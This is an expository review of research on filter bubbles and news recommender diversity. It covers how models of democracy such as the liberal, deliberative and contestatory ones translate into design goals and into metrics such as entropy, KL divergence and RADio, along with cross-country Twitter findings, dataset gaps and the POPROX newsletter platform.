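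Users also need a way to check that the explanations are true. Bozdag proposes outside audits, in which researchers test whether a platform follows its published goals and whether it has any it has not announced. Bobble, which compares search results, is one tool for doing this. But online services have blocked such tools, calling them "unauthorized access" or an "attack", so he asks the services to whitelist approved auditing tools.

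Companies have little commercial reason to agree. Amazon already tells customers when it recommends a product because of an earlier purchase, and lets them exclude that purchase from future recommendations, which presumably helps sales. An audit that revealed an undisclosed preference for advertisers' content would hurt sales. Bozdag concedes that market pressure can make designing for viewpoint diversity very costly, and cites Manders-Huits and Zimmer, two researchers who failed to persuade engineers and managers to build privacy into a software system. He treats this as a limitation of his study and does not solve it. If he is right about the costs, most of these changes are unlikely unless someone outside the companies requires them.

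### Who decides what the filter is for

The thesis also asks designers to discuss their goals with the public before and after they release a tool. Researchers have often told users nothing. The Bing researchers did not tell people about the altered search results even after the trial. In January 2012, Facebook hid some emotional posts from 689,003 users to find out whether emotions spread online. Defenders of such experiments argue that asking for consent first would change how people behave. Jeffrey Hancock, one of the researchers in the Facebook study, later suggested telling users once an experiment is over. This would be more honest than not telling them, but it would be too late for them to refuse to take part.

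Bozdag and van den Hoven do not specify who should choose among the four models, but public discussion is also the closest they come to an answer. They cite the philosopher John Dewey, who saw democracy as a continuing cooperative experiment, and encourage platforms to try several models. They add that systems could eventually use different strategies for different types of users.

This does not settle what to do when the models conflict. If the resident wants a feed without politics and the tenants need her attention, someone has to decide whose claim is stronger, and the method of deciding will favour one model. A survey that counts preferences would suit the liberal model, a citizens' assembly that looks for reasons everyone can accept would suit the deliberative model, and a right of appeal against the platform's decision would suit the contestatory model. Political philosophy has given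 designers a clearer account of these conflicts, but it has not given them a way to resolve them, which critics found missing from Value Sensitive Design.

For an agonist, the platform's own power is part of the problem. Sax's 2022 paper, *Algorithmic News Diversity and Democratic Theory*, argues that people should ask who gains power when a news organisation or platform uses a recommender, as well as what kinds of diversity it should promote. Inside a news organisation, journalists, technologists and business managers may want different things from the software, and outsiders can seldom see who prevailed. Readers then do not know whom to complain to.

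Sax adds that the search for better diversity gives companies a reason to collect more data about readers, and that this data makes readers easier to manipulate. For example, a recommender that adjusted provocative content to what each person could tolerate would need a detailed profile of that person's political reactions. People who use a technology every day also stop noticing it and have less reason to question it. Sax considers recommenders only "a very partial answer" to the problem of news diversity, but does not reject them altogether.

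The political alerts have the same problem. To warn the resident about the plan, the platform must know where she lives, and knowing that she rents would help. The platform could also stop the alerts without explanation, perhaps because the council had started buying advertisements. By Pettit's definition, this ability gives the platform arbitrary power over her even if every alert arrives on time. Published goals and outside audits would make it easier to notice that the alerts had stopped, but she would also need a way to make the platform restore them.

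## Measuring a news feed against a model of democracy

A year before *Breaking the filter bubble* appeared, Bozdag, Gao and two colleagues (2014) tried to measure how well minorities reach a wider public online. In *Does Offline Political Segregation Affect the Filter Bubble?*, they compared Twitter users in the Netherlands, where parties usually govern in coalitions, with users in Turkey, where politics was far more polarized.

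They started with well-known accounts that mainly tweeted about news, such as media outlets, journalists, bloggers and politicians, and sorted them into five political groups in the Netherlands and nine in Turkey. They collected these accounts' tweets for more than a month from January 2013. They also tracked 1,981 Dutch and 1,746 Turkish users who followed the accounts and had retweeted them at least five times.

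Source diversity measures how evenly a user's incoming tweets are spread over the political groups. Like ConsiderIt's score for diverse appeal, it is the entropy of the groups' shares, with the number of groups (five or nine) as the base of the logarithm, so it runs from 0 for a single group to 1 for equal shares. Output diversity applies the same formula to the tweets the user retweets or replies to. Minority access is measured in two ways. "Reach" is the percentage of all minority tweets that arrive in a user's feed, and "exposure" is minorities' percentage share of the feed's tweets from the well-known accounts.

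| Average user | Netherlands | Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| Source diversity, followed accounts only | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Source diversity, including retweets by others | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Output diversity, retweets | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Output diversity, replies | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Minority reach | 15% | 2% |
| Minority exposure | 23% | 2% |

The Netherlands and Turkey are similar in source diversity, and Bozdag and colleagues saw no bubble in either by that measure. The two countries differ greatly in minority access. Minority accounts wrote about 15% of the collected tweets in both, but they supplied 23% of the average Dutch feed and only 2% of the average Turkish one. For 55% of the Turkish users, minority tweets made up less than 5% of the feed.

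Entropy can stay high despite a gap like this because it treats all groups alike. If a Turkish user received equal numbers of tweets from eight of the nine groups and none from the ninth, her source diversity would be log 8 / log 9, or about 0.95. The score would be the same whether the missing group governed the country or had hardly any other way to be heard.

Some of the difference between the countries may come from the definition of a minority. Bozdag and colleagues counted parties with few or no seats in parliament, as well as members of parliament from ethnic minorities. The Dutch list therefore includes established small parties such as the Greens, while the Turkish list includes the Kurdish party BDP. These groups probably faced very different obstacles. Two countries are also too few to show that political segregation caused the gap.

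Twitter did not personalize its timeline at the time, so the gap came from whom people chose to follow and what they chose to retweet. The study is therefore relevant to Sunstein's worry about people who filter for themselves, not to Pariser's worry about hidden filters.

### Whether filter bubbles exist

Bozdag and colleagues conclude that the answer to this question depends on the measure and the country. Studies of recommender systems also have mixed results. Helberger, Karppinen and D'Acunto (2018), in *Exposure diversity as a design principle for recommender systems*, cite a 2014 study of a film recommender that later offered more varied films to people who had followed its recommendations than to people who had not. Van Drunen and Vrijenhoek (2025) cite a less reassuring study of the Danish tabloid Ekstra Bladet, where a recommender led people to read more soft news during an election.

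The two studies reflect different norms. Liberals value a variety of options and could also accept the extra soft news if readers freely chose it, but someone who thinks citizens have a duty to follow politics could not accept it. Neither result shows whether minorities were heard or whether anyone could challenge a decision. Even strong evidence that recommenders do not narrow people's reading would not answer the contestatory and agonistic complaints.

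### Later typologies and the missing model

In a 2018 article, the Amsterdam legal scholar Natali Helberger and her co-authors also argue that the right kind of diversity depends on one's theory of democracy. They describe three perspectives and suggest how to measure success under each. For individual autonomy, designers could check whether users are satisfied, know their options and use the settings. For deliberation, they could check whether people engage with opposing views and refer to them in debate. Under the "adversarial" perspective, which draws on Mouffe and Young, success requires that minority and controversial views be visible and, ultimately, that political change follow.

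Helberger and colleagues found some experiments that suited deliberation but had even more trouble finding adversarial ones. This is consistent with the gap Bozdag and van den Hoven reported, though neither team searched systematically. Helberger and colleagues also discuss the research project behind Balancer alongside tools that balance viewpoints, which supports treating Balancer as deliberative rather than liberal.

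Bozdag and van den Hoven's closest candidate for an adversarial design is software that recommends less popular items. This assumes that minority views are among those items, but many of the items, such as old recipes and match reports, have nothing to do with minority views. They doubt that the market will produce anything more ambitious and look to public service media instead. As a precedent for regulation, they mention European law that lets states set rules for electronic programme guides, partly so that viewers can easily find public service programmes.

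Helberger (2019), in *On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders*, expands the scheme to four types of recommender. A liberal recommender follows the user's interests, whatever they are. A participatory one draws attention to what citizens should know, and might encourage a sports fan to read political news. A deliberative one gives opposing views equal space and favors a calm tone. The critical recommender, which Helberger only sketches, directs readers toward marginalized voices and includes emotional or provocative content.

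Helberger also sees some good in filter bubbles. A liberal can value a bubble that deepens an expert's knowledge. A bubble can also give marginalized people a place to join forces and find the courage to speak out, as the tenants' group might have done in the redevelopment case.

Neither article cites *Breaking the filter bubble*, and the only paper by Bozdag that the 2018 article cites is an earlier one on bias in filtering. The similarities are therefore not evidence of influence. They may come from shared reading, since Bozdag's Twitter study and Helberger's 2019 article both use David Held's textbook *Models of Democracy*.

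Neither scheme includes the contestatory model as a separate type. Helberger uses "republican" for the participatory family, to mean civic virtue and the common good rather than Pettit's freedom from arbitrary power. Contestation appears under the adversarial perspective, as dissent in public debate. The "burglar alarm", which alerts people to acute problems, appears under the liberal model. The resident could therefore get her warning from one type of recommender and the tenants could get their audience from another, but no type includes a way to make the council respond.

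### Five measures and their targets

Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues (2020), in *Recommenders with a mission*, turned Helberger's four types into numbers. Helberger was one of the co-authors, and this paper does not cite Bozdag either. It proposes five measures:

- **Calibration** compares the topics and style of the recommended articles with those the user has read before.
- **Fragmentation** is the extent to which different users get different news stories.
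- **Activation** compares the strength of emotion in the recommended articles with that in all available articles, using software that scores how positive or negative a text is.
- **Representation** compares the mix of opinions in the feed with a target mix.
- **Alternative voices** compares how often people from minority and majority groups appear.

Each model has its own targets, and some measures do not matter to some models.

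| | Liberal | Participatory | Deliberative | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match to user's past topics | close | loose | – | – |
| Match to user's preferred style | close | close | – | – |
| Fragmentation | high | low | low | – |
| Activation | – | medium | low | high |
| Representation | – | proportional | equal | reversed |
| Alternative voices | – | medium | – | high |

Representation uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

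Representation = Σ *p*(*o*) ln [*p*(*o*) / *q*(*o*)]

Here *p*(*o*) is the target share of opinion *o* and *q*(*o*) is its share in the feed. A score of 0 means the feed matches the target exactly.

Suppose that 60% of the opinions in the available articles are for the council's redevelopment plan, 30% are for changing it and 10% are for repairing the flats instead. The resident's feed has the same 60/30/10 split. A participatory recommender is meant to represent opinions proportionally, so the target is also 60/30/10 and the divergence is 0.

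A deliberative recommender aims for equal thirds, so the divergence is ⅓ ln(0.333/0.6) + ⅓ ln(0.333/0.3) + ⅓ ln(0.333/0.1), or about 0.24. A critical recommender reverses the feed's proportions and aims for 10/30/60. The middle term is zero because the target and actual shares are both 30%, so the divergence is 0.1 ln(0.1/0.6) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.1), or about 0.90. The same feed is therefore perfect by the participatory standard, mediocre by the deliberative one and poor by the critical one.

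Vrijenhoek and colleagues do not specify how to reverse a distribution. The calculation above swaps the largest and smallest shares. Making each share inversely proportional to its original value instead changes the target to roughly 11/22/67 and raises the divergence to about 1.01. The proportional target, which matches the mix of available articles, has a different weakness. If the local newspaper rarely interviewed tenants, a feed that scores 0 against this target repeats that bias.

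The formula for alternative voices is a ratio:

Alternative voices = (*q*⁺ / *p*⁺) / (*q*⁻ / *p*⁻)

In this formula, *q*⁺ and *p*⁺ are the numbers of times people from minority groups appear in the feed and in all available articles, respectively, and *q*⁻ and *p*⁻ are the same counts for the majority. A ratio of 1 means the two groups appear in the same proportions in the feed as in the available articles. A ratio above 1 means the minority is over-represented in the feed. The preprint reverses this at one point, describing a value above 1 as a sign of more people from the majority.

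The Twitter study shows how much the direction matters. Minorities wrote about 15% of the collected tweets and 2% of those in the average Turkish feed, a ratio of about 0.12. In the average Dutch feed, their share was 23% and the ratio about 1.7. A reader who followed the preprint's mistaken sentence would conclude that Turkish feeds favoured minorities and Dutch feeds neglected them.

Even with the sentence corrected, the ratio is hard to use. Software that guesses ethnicity or gender from names makes mistakes, and Vrijenhoek and colleagues warn that existing methods systematically misclassify transgender people. The ratio also counts mentions, so an article in which the council leader complains about three named tenants would raise the score without quoting any of them. Bozdag and colleagues avoided this problem by counting tweets according to who wrote them.

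None of the five measures covers contestation, as Vrijenhoek and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest that researchers could approximate it by counting replies and shares after people have seen the recommendations. These counts would show whether the tenants' post drew a strong reaction, but not whether the council had to reconsider.

### Ranking and the problem of direction

The five scores still used different scales, and most of them ignored an article's position in the list. In *RADio*, Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues (2022) replaced them with a single method. It compares distributions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetrical version of the Kullback–Leibler formula that always lies between 0 and 1. It also weights each article by one divided by its rank. If only one article in a list of ten gives the tenants' view, its weighted share is about 34% in first place and about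 3% in last place.

They tested RADio on MIND, a Microsoft dataset of clicks by a million MSN News users over six weeks in 2019. They compared four neural recommenders with a list of the most popular articles and a random selection. The random selection had the highest divergence on every measure. It scored 0.26 on representation, against 0.12 to 0.14 for the others, and 0.07 on alternative voices, against 0.03 to 0.04.

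The critical model calls for high divergence on both measures, so the random selection scored as the best critical recommender. Vrijenhoek and colleagues do not accept this result and say that developers should improve on these scores. But the problem is in the measure itself, because high divergence shows only that a feed differs from the available articles, and a feed that leaves minorities out also differs from them. The 2020 version avoided this problem by reversing the target for representation and using a ratio for alternative voices.

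The data were also crude. RADio counted someone as a "minority voice" if software recognized their name in an article but could not link it to a Wikipedia page. A tenant would count, but so would the council's press officer, while a famous politician from an ethnic minority would not.

Later work has moved the measure further from minorities. *Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025) defines "alternative voices" as the difference between the frames of the recommended articles and those in the user's reading history. A frame is the angle an article takes on a story, such as an economic or moral one. A football fan's recommendations could therefore score high if they covered the economics of housing, even if none of the articles mentioned tenants.

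### Frames, datasets and a working newsletter

Dattawad, Daffara and Ceron (2025), in *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations*, tested whether a recommender can deliberately vary frames. They had a language model assign one of 15 frames to each article in a Brazilian and a Danish dataset. Their recommender added two scores for each article, one for how similar its content was to what the user had clicked on and one for how similar its frame was. They multiplied the frame score by a weight between −1 and 1, with negative weights favouring unfamiliar frames.

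With the weight at −1, Brazilian users got an average of 1.8 new frames, but Danish users got only 0.2. The Danish users had already seen 11.8 frames on average, compared with 3.8 for the Brazilians, so there were few new ones left to show them.

Adding the frame score made the system worse at predicting clicks. The usual measure is the probability that the system ranks an article the user clicked on above one the user ignored. In the Brazilian data, this fell from 78% without the frame score to 67% with it. In the Danish data, the paper's text reports a drop of one or two percentage points, but its results show a drop of about five at full diversification, from 61% to 56%. The smaller figure fits a milder setting of −0.4.

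The language model often mislabelled frames, choosing the right one for only 53% of a set of Portuguese articles that people had labelled by hand. Frames are also a poor substitute for opinions, because two articles can both treat the redevelopment as an economic matter and still disagree about whether it should go ahead. Because the researchers worked from old click records, nobody read the new recommendations, so the trial cannot show whether unfamiliar frames change anyone's understanding.

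Improving these measures would require better data. Van Drunen and Vrijenhoek examined 171 technical papers from 2022 to 2024 that built and tested a news recommender, and found that 57% used the MIND dataset. Only 30% of MIND's articles are news, and all political news has the single label "politics". The dataset does not record the viewpoints in the articles or which social groups the readers belong to. Its links to the full articles no longer work. User identities reset after 24 hours, so researchers can't follow how someone's reading changes over months.

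The other three widely used datasets, from Norway, Brazil and Denmark, also lack information about viewpoints, and none of the four covers a major election. Van Drunen and Vrijenhoek argue that one better dataset would not be enough, because parties, minorities and disputes differ between countries and change over time. They want European states to support public datasets, but find that current EU law does little to help. The Digital Services Act gives researchers access to data for studying the effects of large platforms, though probably not for building alternatives to them.

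Higley, Burke and colleagues (2025), in *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building*, describe how such gaps affected their work. Since January 2025, their research platform, POPROX, has emailed subscribers a daily personalized selection of Associated Press articles. The researchers had no click data of their own at the start, so they trained an existing model on MIND. That model uses only headlines, not the detailed topic labels that the Associated Press supplies.

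Methods for reducing bias and increasing fairness or diversity proved hard to combine. Many reorder the same list, so one can undo the effect of another, and some have conflicting goals. A publisher that wanted to give opinions equal space and minorities extra prominence could run into this problem even if each method worked well alone.

More surprisingly, Higley and colleagues found little help with a basic liberal requirement, that readers control their own filters. Commercial services often let readers choose their topics, but the team found no research on news recommenders that used such choices. They built their own version, in which subscribers rate 14 topics from "Not at all interested" to "Very interested". They still have no settled way to balance these ratings against clicks, and rely largely on trying out the results themselves. They also worry that readers with more control may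 see less of the news that editors think they need.
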